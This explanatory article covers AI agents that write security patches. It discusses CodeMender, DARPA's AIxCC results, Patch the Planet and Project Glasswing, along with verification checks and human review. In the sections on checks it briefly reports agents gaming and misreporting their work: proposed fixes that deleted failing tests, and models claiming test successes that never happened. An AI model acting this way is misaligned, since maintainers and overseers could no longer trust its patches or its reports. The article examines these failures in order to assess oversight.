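# Autonomous agents that fix software vulnerabilities: risks and oversight

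## What a vulnerability remediation agent does

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow, such as reading another user's data or running code on someone else's machine. A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw. Until recently, a person almost always wrote the patch, often a maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes into the project. A remediation agent is an AI system that starts from a reported vulnerability, edits the code to fix it, and proposes or applies the change.

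A vulnerability remediation system is an agent because it works in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, contrasts agents with a bare language model, which receives one prompt and returns one answer. An agent looks at the current state, such as an error message or a file, picks an action such as running a test, carries it out, and reasons over the result before picking the next action. In repair work, it can try a fix, see it fail, and try another.

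The running example here is CodeMender, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that in six months it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, including some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Google turned it into a product in July 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). Eight days later, Google connected it to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that searches for bugs in open-source software.

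Automated program repair is older than language models. GenProg, a system from 2009, made small random edits to a program and kept the variants that passed more of its tests, so its patches could be no better than the tests. With language models, the edits no longer had to be random. *AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024) described an early Google pipeline for bugs found by sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program and report errors such as misuse of memory. A small separate model predicted which file needed changing, a language model rewrote it, and tests filtered the results. The pipeline fixed 15% of the bugs. Later in 2024 came CodeRover-S, an agent that decided for itself which code to look up. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that it stopped the crash in 52.4% of 588 real vulnerabilities. Teams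 were already building such systems for the AIxCC competition. By September 2026, the three best agents tested in *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) could stop the original crash in more than 97% of 213 tasks, though fuller checks cut their success to between 57% and 59%. These percentages rest on different bugs and different definitions of a fix, so they don't form a trend, although 57% under strict checks is far higher than 15%.

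### One flaw, from report to release

Suppose a small C library reads image files. It reads the width and the number of colour channels from the start of the file and sets aside memory for one row of the picture. A picture 100 pixels wide with three channels gets 300 bytes. The file format also allows an optional, rarely used block that adds a channel for transparency. The code for this block raises the channel count to four but does not set aside more memory. The library then writes 400 bytes into a space for 300, and the last 100 overwrite whatever is next in memory. Programmers call this a heap buffer overflow. An attacker who controls those 100 bytes may be able to take over the program.

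OSS-Fuzz finds the flaw by fuzzing, or running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. Its report contains the file that caused the crash (the proof-of-concept input) and a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program stopped. A report from a person or another AI might instead be a page of prose with nothing to run. Somebody then has to decide whether a prose report describes a real problem, and there are many to check. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

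The agent first tries to reproduce the fault by building the library with a sanitizer and running it on the crashing file. If the crash recurs, the agent has confirmed the fault and has a test for its fix. When a finding doesn't include a working input, CodeMender tries to write and run an exploit, according to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*.

The agent next looks for the cause, which is usually the hard part. In the invented case, the stack trace points to the decoder, where the program stopped, but the mistake is in the code for the optional block. Popa and Flynn describe a real case in which the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, but the actual error was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements as it read them. CodeMender has a debugger and a source code browser for tracing a crash back to its cause. CodeRover-S runs the crashing input and records which functions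 call which, because a fuzzer's report doesn't include an explanation of the crash. Other designs split the work between several models. One design in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) has separate agents for diagnosing the fault, planning the change, writing the edit, validating it, and working out what went wrong when validation fails.

The right edit is a root-cause fix, a few lines that enlarge the row whenever the optional block adds a channel. An easy but wrong edit is to make the decoder stop writing at 300 bytes. This stops the crash but damages transparent pictures, and if a second function that makes thumbnails fills the same row, that function still overflows it.

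After each edit, the agent validates the result. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) compiles the program, then replays the crashing input, then runs the project's existing tests. Any failure goes back to the model for use in the next attempt. The run ends at the first patch that passes all three checks, or after 150 turns. The agent does not look for a better patch once one passes, so in practice the checks determine what counts as a fix.

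In the commercial version of CodeMender, Google hosts the part that does the reasoning. A client program on the customer's machine sends it snippets of code and carries out its commands, optionally inside a sandbox that limits what those commands can access.

Once a patch has passed, the agent can open a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review. The project's continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests every proposed change, runs again. A maintainer reads the change and merges it. This fixes the source code, but users remain vulnerable until they are running the new version. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) lists the steps that can remain after a vendor finishes a patch: testing, review by partners (mobile carriers must accept some phone updates), delivery, and sometimes a restart before the new code takes effect. If the patch is for a library,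 every program that includes the library must also adopt the new version.

### What each check can show

It helps to put the wrong patch, the one that cuts the row short, through the checks one at a time.

It compiles. This shows that the edit is valid C, and very little more.

It probably passes the existing tests too, because if any test picture had used the optional block, the flaw would likely have been found earlier. Vulnerabilities tend to be in cases the developers did not think to test. An agent that can edit the tests can also change them so that they pass, and Nowakowski and Keller saw suggested fixes that removed the failing test. A model may also report a success that never happened, so the Google repair agent in *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) confirms that the tests ran, or runs them again, before a developer sees the fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability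 Patching Benchmarks* (2026) withholds the test that the project's developers wrote for the flaw until the agent has finished.

The next step is to replay the proof-of-concept input. The wrong patch passes this check too, because the extra 100 bytes never reach memory. A replay shows only that one input no longer causes one crash. Even that result can be wrong when a flaw depends on timing and appears only occasionally, so the same benchmark replays each input ten times.

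Fuzzing the patched program is the first check with a fair chance of catching the mistake. A fuzzer that starts from the crashing file may find a variant that reaches the thumbnail function, where the program still overflows. The choice of fuzzer makes a large difference. Shen and colleagues used one that follows the path of the original crash and then branches off. In ten minutes, it produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, while ordinary undirected fuzzing produced 4. But fuzzers of this kind look for crashes, so they would miss a patch that damages the picture without crashing the program. A ten-minute run that finds no crashes also doesn't prove that none remain.

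Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can reach paths that no input happened to take. It might detect that the thumbnail function writes more than the row can hold. It can also raise false alarms because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, these tools work from a cautious approximation of what the program does. CodeMender also has SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. In a simple case, a solver could prove that no combination of width and channels leads to a write outside the row. Such a proof would cover memory safety but not whether the picture is right.

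The obvious way to catch the remaining problem, the damaged pictures, is to run the old and new versions on the same files and compare the outputs. The outputs match on ordinary three-channel pictures. On pictures with the optional block, the old version is the broken one, so there is no correct output to compare against. Benchmarks solve this by comparing the agent's patch with a fix that people have already written or checked. Meta's AutoPatchBench uses a debugger to compare variables inside the two running programs. Shen and colleagues compare only the final output, because two correct programs can have different intermediate states. They also leave out any input that crashed the old version, so that a patch can reject a malicious file outright. This would also let the damaged transparent pictures through, unless one of the project's own tests covered them.

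Comparing an agent's patch with a human fix still misses some bad patches. Security experts rejected seven of the twelve patches that had passed Meta's comparison. An agent working on a new vulnerability also has no human fix to compare against, so this most demanding of the automatic checks is available mainly for vulnerabilities that people have already fixed.

As a last resort, a second model can read the patch and judge it. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google does this. Builds and tests first remove the obvious failures. A model then uses the bug report and the original code to specify what a correct fix should do, and another model call judges the patch against that specification. On 198 bugs in which a Java program tried to use an object that did not exist, the share of patches that people judged correct rose from 38% to 62%. The judge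 therefore helps a good deal but still accepts many bad patches. A judge can also reject good patches. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), Meta's judge caught 72 unacceptable patches but wrongly rejected 11 acceptable ones.

Unlike every other check here, a judge could spot the shortened row just by reading the code, without a picture to test. But it measures the fix against a specification, which Cambronero and colleagues warn may be wrong and mislead the judge. Since the specification draws on the bug report, an error in the report can carry over into the judge's assessment of the fix.

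CodeMender can use nearly all of these methods. Popa and Flynn list static and dynamic analysis, fuzzing, comparison testing, SMT solvers and a model that critiques each change. They also show the agent revising an edit after its judge found that a function no longer behaved as before. Their announcement gives no figures for how many bad patches each method stops. The fix command in Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* follows a simpler routine. It applies the patch to a copy of the code, builds it, runs the unit tests and replays the exploit, and the wrong patch for the image library would pass all of these checks.

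### What the agent reads, and who writes it

A remediation agent reads a great deal besides code, and much of it comes from people the project does not know.

| Material | What the agent gets from it | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory (a published notice of a vulnerability) | Affected versions, nature of the flaw, the fix | Maintainers or the staff of a vulnerability database, often working from an outsider's account |
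| Public issue | Symptoms, steps to reproduce, a guess at the cause | On most open projects, anyone with an account |
| Private report or scanner finding | The same, sometimes with a suggested patch | Outside researchers, strangers, other AI systems |
| Crash log | Type of error, stack trace | A sanitizer, though the contents depend on the input that caused the crash |
| Proof-of-concept input | A way to trigger the flaw | A fuzzer, or whoever sent the report |
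| Code comments | What the code is meant to do | Anyone whose contribution the project has ever merged, and the authors of any code it copied in |
| Dependency documentation | How an outside component should behave | That component's maintainers and contributors |

An agent can test some of the information it is given by running code, for example to see whether a crash recurs. It cannot do this for an advisory's claim about which function is at fault, or for a comment stating that an earlier step has already checked a value.

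Low-quality vulnerability reports burdened maintainers before any agent acted on them. For that reason, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, promised in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* to improve its private reporting features. Now a model may also write the reports. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends AI-written vulnerability reports, without human review, to projects that sign up for them.

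One of those projects was curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks. Its lead developer described the result in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). On November 5, 2026, the project received 45 vulnerability reports at once, with inputs to reproduce the faults and in many cases a suggested patch. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. All the reports were made in good faith, and 41 pointed to something worth fixing. But the remaining report described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw. An agent that made the recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about and filed the change as a security fix.

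### Four degrees of autonomy

How much damage a wrong patch does depends on what the agent may do with it.

At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent suggests a fix and a person decides what to do with it. According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, the CodeMender product delivers a list of changed lines, which a developer must approve before they enter the repository. CodeMender's arrangement with OSS-Fuzz is similar. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that patches come attached to the vulnerability report unless a project opts out. Some safeguards are optional even at this level. CodeMender asks before it changes each file on the developer's machine, but one option turns off these prompts and another removes the sandbox.

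An agent that opens pull requests has slightly more power and takes up much more of other people's time, because a maintainer must read each request or at least close it. Kilian and Ingram concede that many projects have received AI patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Google therefore checks each project's rules first and sends nothing to projects that bar AI-written code.

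With auto-merge, the change enters the project as soon as its automatic checks pass, without anyone's approval. This is a bigger step than the previous one because it removes the maintainer's review, which would have weighed the code itself along with the test results. The patch that cuts the image row short passes the checks, so it enters the project.

An agent that deploys patches also puts the new code into use, on a company's servers or its customers' devices. The stages that Silvanovich lists between a finished patch and an updated device take time, but they also give people chances to notice a mistake. How many of these stages remain depends as much on the system around the agent as on the agent itself. CodeMender can run unattended inside an automated pipeline. Google's stated rule is that a developer approves every change, but the customer builds the pipeline and decides what happens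 to the patch at the end.

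## The case for patching at machine speed

Some people would let that patch go straight through. They point out that software contains far more flaws than anyone has time to fix. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made this point when it ran a competition for autonomous patching systems. In *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the results, DARPA director Stephen Winchell called insecure software "a problem that is beyond human scale". Andrew Carney, who managed the competition, added that automated bug finding already gets a lot of effort, and that the gap is in producing good patches in time.

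Neither of them proposed excluding maintainers from the decision. The stronger position is that a patch should wait only briefly for human review, or not at all. This also requires believing that attackers now move faster than reviewers, that agents write good enough patches, and that a security fix is no riskier than the other agent-written code companies already run.

### How fast attackers move

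The main evidence on speed comes from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients. For vulnerabilities that attackers have used, Mandiant measures the time to exploit as the number of days from the patch to the first known attack, which is negative if the attack came first. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated it at minus seven days for 2025.

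Even when the average is below zero, some patches can arrive before the first attack. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before a patch exists, and an n-day if the first attack comes afterwards. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws 30 days before their patches and a third flaw 39 days after. The mean is minus seven days, yet everyone running the program with the third flaw had more than five weeks to update. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reported 97 zero-days and 41 n-days in Mandiant's sample for 2023, and the mean that year was still plus five days. The average also excludes flaws that nobody ever attacks, and counting them would make the situation look less alarming.

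Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 zero-days that attackers used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a rise in zero-days does not explain the fall since 2023 either. The timing or the mix of flaws in the sample must have changed.

For a zero-day, quicker approval of patches can't prevent the first attack. To do that, an agent would have to find the flaw before attackers did, which is an argument for having agents look for bugs and supply patches for them, roughly as CodeMender does with OSS-Fuzz. Faster patching can still limit the damage afterwards. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw attackers exploit most in 2025 were all zero-days, and more attackers began exploiting them once patches were out. At least two groups used the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before the patch, and three more used it afterwards.

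Speed ought to matter most for the n-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* gives the timing for 2023: attackers exploited 5 of 41 n-days (12%) within a day of the patch's release, 12 (29%) within a week and 23 (56%) within a month. The real intervals may be shorter, because victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or the quarter. But the intervals start at the patch's release, when any review has normally finished, so a maintainer who spends three days checking a fix in private uses up none of that time. These figures are a reason to install fixes quickly, which an organisation can do whether or not a person approved them first.

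This defence of review fails if the fix is public while it awaits review. In November 2026, Google's threat analysts reported that they had, for the first time, found attackers using an AI system that turned published patches into working attacks without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The system was on an exposed server, next to data stolen from victims, and its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Two months earlier, the analysts had said they had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. They now think attackers may gain more from exploiting flaws with published patches than from hunting for new ones.

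Riley also describes two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers that attackers were already exploiting in late August. Security researchers using language models had working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. Its operators probably used language models too.

Pull requests on open-source projects are usually public. If one contains a security fix and waits a week for a reviewer, anyone running such a system has that week to attack users who cannot yet install the fix. This is probably the best argument for patching quickly, although it's equally an argument for reviewing security fixes in private.

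Google sells both CodeMender and Mandiant's services, so it gains when customers conclude that they need faster tools. Its own consultants nevertheless draw cautious conclusions. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) opens with the figure of minus seven days, then recommends combining agents with fixed controls and human judgement. Kutscher attributed the vast majority of the 2025 break-ins to human and systemic failures rather than to AI, although that assessment predates the November find.

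### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Speed is only useful if the patches work. The largest public test of whether they do is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and each finalist received $2 million to improve its system. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from its database, the teams' code and conversations with those involved. The group has ties to the competition through Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise it.

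The organisers copied 24 real open-source projects, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws in the copies. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelled on old ones, so that these could not have been in any language model's training data. Some tasks imitated a new release, and the system had twelve hours to search the whole codebase. Others imitated a newly merged change, which the system had six hours to examine. The systems also received 13 alerts like those produced by static analysis tools, five of them false, and had to identify the real ones.

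The scored round ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and its system had to divide both among the tasks by itself. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, wrote that "human interaction was strictly prohibited." The teams could not even log in to restart a crashed system.

A proof-of-concept input was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on an alert up to 1. A system could earn up to 7 more by correctly linking the input, patch and alert that belonged to the same flaw, but it lost points for a wrong link. The organisers tested each patch by replaying their own inputs for that flaw and those found by all seven teams. This is a stricter check than replaying only the input the agent started from.

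Points for inputs, patches and verdicts fell over time, reaching half their initial value at the deadline. A patch submitted halfway through the window earned 4.5 points instead of 6. Errors lowered scores much less than delay did. The organisers multiplied a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, and a team with 50% accuracy lost about 6%.

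Under the scoring rules, patches that a team held until the deadline to check lost half their points, while a team that got half its submissions wrong lost 6% of the points from its correct ones. A patch that failed the project's functional tests scored nothing but didn't count as an error, because the organisers assumed that continuous integration would catch it. They kept the penalty for errors low because they wanted teams to experiment. No maintainer would weigh delay and error this way, and the results should be read with that in mind.

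#### Planted flaws

DARPA has published two totals for the planted flaws, 70 and 63. The host of its podcast gave 70. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reports that the systems found 77% and patched 61%, which is 54 and 43 flaws out of 70. According to an editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competition's administrator reviewed the figures and settled on 63. Zhang, Park and colleagues also count 63, spread over 48 scored challenges.

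The systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). A sentence in DARPA's release describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but the systems patched 80% of the flaws they identified. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of planted flaws and patched 25%.

These percentages pool the work of all seven systems, so a flaw counts as patched if any one of them fixed it. Trail of Bits, in second place, found 28 flaws and patched 19, or 30% of the total. A project that adopted only one of these systems would have had a patch rate closer to 30% than to 68%.

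The table combines the scores from Zhang, Park and colleagues with the spending figures that Trail of Bits published. The final scores include points for alerts and links, and all points are shown after the accuracy penalty.

| Team | Points for inputs | Points for patches | Points lost to the accuracy penalty | Final score | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 0.4 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
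| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 0.6 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 16.3 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 13.5 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 9.6 | $7,200 |

Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped producing output after the third and fourth of seven phases, respectively. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. An engineer on call might have fixed some of these problems in minutes, so the ban on human help probably made the agents look worse at patching than they were.

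Accuracy varied even more. By the competition's count, 83.8% of Team Atlanta's patches were accurate, against 31.7% of Theori's and 23.3% of Fuzzing Brain's. Redundant patches also counted as inaccurate, and the two low scorers sent most of their bad patches in bursts on one or two challenges, so these figures don't show that two-thirds of Theori's fixes were wrong. The rules encouraged such submissions by penalizing them lightly. Theori lost only about 7% of its score, though that was enough to drop it from second place to third. Even the accurate patches had only passed automatic checks. When reviewers later read patches that two simpler agents had written for the same flaws, they rejected more than a third of those that had passed automatic checks.

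#### Time and cost

The systems submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. Kathleen Fisher, who heads the DARPA office behind the competition, called both figures "game changing" on the podcast. It isn't clear what counts as a task. DARPA's release gives $152 as the average cost per competition task, while Fisher gave it as the cost per successful task. The seven teams spent about $355,000 in total, or more than $1,000 per team for each of the 48 scored challenges, so a task must be much smaller than a challenge.

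The cost per patch is a more useful number for anyone planning to run such a system. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and got 19 patches, or about $2,100 each, including the search for the flaw. That is still cheap. DARPA compares its $152 with bug bounties, the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. But a bounty normally pays for finding a flaw, and somebody still has to write and check the fix.

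The 45 minutes also cover only part of the wait, and in health care an agent that writes a patch in under an hour removes almost none of it. At the award ceremony, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said that patching a flaw in health care can take 491 days on average, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries. He said this was because hospitals run around the clock, can't reboot, and depend on old, specialised devices.

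#### Real flaws

Because the code was real, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these in August 2025, six in C and twelve in Java. According to CyberScoop, the systems patched eleven of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects and found that the systems had patched twelve of them.

The failure to patch any of the six flaws is evidence against the view that agents are ready to patch unaided. Six is a small sample, but bad luck alone is a poor explanation, because the systems had patched four in five of the planted flaws they found, and DARPA saw similar success in both languages there. Some of the systems may have been down at the time, or planted flaws may be easier to fix than real ones. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing, without any language model, could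 trigger 30 of the 40 planted C flaws, so many of them were not well hidden. Whatever the cause, the failure matters because much of the software that fuzzers test, like the image library in the earlier example, is written in C.

AIxCC showed that a machine can produce plausible patches for unfamiliar code without human involvement, often enough and cheaply enough to matter. The language models behind these systems are now well over a year old, and Fisher expected the results to be "the worst it's ever going to be". The results of newer agents in PatchBench suggest she was right. But the competition did not test merging patches without review. The planted flaws were in copies of the software that nobody used, and the real ones were reported to the projects' maintainers through the usual private channels.

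### Is a security fix just another change?

The remaining argument is that a company that already ships features written by coding agents has accepted the risk of agent-written code, and a security fix is one more such change. This argument doesn't depend on benchmarks, and it comes mostly from people who sell the tools. Klippert (2026), in *The StackHawk agent found a vulnerability. Embrace the auto-fix*, makes it on the blog of StackHawk, whose agent finds flaws in running applications and applies fixes. StackHawk has an obvious interest in persuading customers to accept those fixes.

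Klippert defends a fairly modest use of agents. The agent finds a flaw by sending requests to the application, edits the code on the developer's own machine, rebuilds the application and repeats the request to confirm that the flaw is fixed. The change then goes through code review, integration tests and continuous integration like any other. It would be odd for a company to accept new features from an agent after these checks but refuse its small security fixes.

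Klippert acknowledges that the tests are the weak point. Tests cover security behaviour more thinly than they cover features. If an agent changes the checkout page, the company probably has tests for checkout, but an agent fixing a vulnerability is editing code in which the existing tests have already missed a flaw.

Klippert's answer is to repeat the request, which checks the one thing the old tests did not. But this only replays the proof-of-concept input, and Klippert relies on code review and the integration tests to catch anything else the fix broke. Neither the replay nor those tests cover other routes to the same defect, or nearby legitimate uses that nobody thought to test. The wrong patch for the image library fails in these untested cases.

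Mistakes of this kind are also harder to notice later. Customers complain when an agent breaks a feature, but if it closes only one of two routes to a flaw, ordinary users see nothing wrong and the team marks the flaw as fixed. An attacker may be the first to discover the route that is still open.

Passing tests are therefore weaker evidence for a security fix than for a new feature. This doesn't show that agents write worse fixes than people do. A developer who patches the same flaw works with the same thin tests, and Klippert is right that the blind spot exists whoever writes the fix. It matters less in the process Klippert describes, because a reviewer still reads the change. But Klippert adds that for teams that auto-merge, "the same principle applies" one step further down the pipeline. The decision to merge then rests on the repeated request and on tests that had already missed the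 flaw once.

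## The case for expert approval of every patch

The opposing view is that someone who knows the codebase should read and approve every agent's patch before anyone merges it. A maintainer of the image library knows things that its tests don't cover, such as that the thumbnail function fills the same row as the decoder and that some users depend on transparent pictures. The patch that cuts the row short should look wrong to that maintainer even though it passes every test.

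Anthropic, the company behind OSS Scanner and the Claude models, supports expert approval of every patch. The password-manager company 1Password asked the AI laboratories for comment after finding that only about a quarter of their models' patches were clean fixes. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic replied that patch writing has outpaced patch checking. It recommended checking patches by running them rather than only reading them, and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers "at current model capabilities", which leaves it free to drop the rule when models improve. In support, Anthropic cited its own earlier statement that security now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch what AI finds. The error rate 1Password found is a better argument for the rule, because Anthropic's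 statement is mostly about a backlog of reported flaws.

"Expert approval" can refer to two steps. First, an engineer working for the agent's developer, or for a partner, may screen a patch so that the project's maintainer sees fewer bad ones. The maintainer then decides whether the patch enters the project. Hardly anyone in open source proposes to take that decision away from maintainers, and the rules that have changed since 2025 concern the screening.

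### Who reviews the patches now

DeepMind researchers at first reviewed every CodeMender patch before it went to a project, so all 72 fixes from the first six months had passed human review. Popa and Flynn, who reported this in October 2025, called the approach cautious and planned to increase the volume gradually.

By July 2026, OSS-Fuzz had begun attaching CodeMender's patches to its bug reports. Google engineers still reviewed each one, but Kilian and Ingram call this "a temporary measure during this beta phase". The service covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects, and maintainers who receive a private report can send comments back to Google's reviewers. Once Google's engineers stop reviewing patches, the maintainer will be the first person to read each one. Kilian and Ingram don't give a newer total than 72 or the share of patches that Google's engineers reject. The rejection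 rate would be more useful, because it would show how many bad patches will reach maintainers after that.

In the commercial version of CodeMender, the customer's own developers do all the reviewing. Google Cloud states this rule on the same page where it tells customers they can "eliminate manual verification and patching". It explains there that it means removing a bottleneck while keeping developers involved, but a customer who buys the tool to get rid of manual verification may not do much of it.

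OpenAI pays for more human attention in its Patch the Planet programme, which began in June 2026 with Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in AIxCC. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each codebase, using OpenAI's models to look for bugs, discarding false reports and preparing fixes with the maintainers. *Introducing Patch the Planet*, by Trail of Bits, reports that in the first week engineers worked with 19 projects, including curl and Python, and opened 64 public pull requests, of which maintainers merged 37. More than 30 projects had joined by then. The merged requests included security fixes, but also tests, automatic scanning and features that maintainers had been meaning to write.

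The programme has since grown a good deal, and Trail of Bits' running counter lists 72 codebases, 2,055 reported issues and 679 written patches. Maintainers have merged 472 of those patches, or 70%, and 207 are still open. The other 1,376 issues, two-thirds of the total, have no patch. Since a slightly earlier reading, the counter had gained 19 issues and six merges but no new patches. The interval was short, so this may mean little, but the programme was finding bugs faster than it fixed them, even though it was built around writing patches.

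Trail of Bits engineers still check findings before maintainers see them, as they did at the launch. But the company has published two tools that let engineers delegate patch writing and the search for side effects to agents, so part of the expert's job is moving to the agent here too.

Anthropic now has two sets of rules. Under the standard set, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms a finding before the company reports it. If Anthropic's tools produced a candidate patch, the company attaches it, labels its origin and offers to help the maintainer turn it into a production-quality fix. The company also tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

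OSS Scanner, which opened in October 2026, skips the human check for projects that ask it to. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), is that the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and people had managed to review about 6,000. Anthropic tested the quality of the unreviewed findings by having professional testers examine 97 serious ones from an early version of the scanner, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. This is a good result for the reports, but it doesn't show whether the patches suggested alongside them are any good.

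### Project Glasswing's patching record

Project Glasswing provides the largest public record of people having to check a model's findings and fix the vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of companies and open-source organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability. About 50 partners searched their own software with it, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

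After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't track what happened to those flaws, because companies often fix their own products quietly. The open-source half is easier to track because Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, preserved some of the dashboard's figures from May. The table covers flaws of every severity.

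| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

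By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them, and Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number that month. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Anthropic was also adding work to an already overloaded system.

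By November, the first of these explanations no longer accounted for the gap, because the 90 days had run out for everything reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 early reports, 967 would still have no known patch. Some of the 967 need none, because the report was wrong or repeated a known flaw, and maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it.

Maintainers also don't see the findings that are still waiting to be reported. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 of them valid, yet Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings to maintainers after such a review. The difference includes duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also includes many confirmed flaws it has lacked the capacity to report. Anyone who wants experts to screen every finding has to accept that flaws will stay in the software while reports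 wait, and that somebody else may find them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic told them.

#### Can anyone check the figures?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer and well-known security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized the May update. He observed that almost none of the flaws had a patch, found something "fishy" in the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

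Anthropic has a decent reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, since publishing them would help attackers. To partly make up for this secrecy, it keeps a public ledger of hashes, which are short strings computed from a text. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different hash. Anthropic publishes the hash of a finding first and the text later, so anyone can confirm the company hasn't altered the text in between. This works, but it proves little, because a hash doesn't show that the flaw is real and the ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records. In November, the ledger also had only 7,349 entries for 37,966 candidates.

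Flaws with public records are better evidence. By November, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, had found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic. So anyone can inspect a few hundred of the findings, but the rest of Schneier's objection stands.

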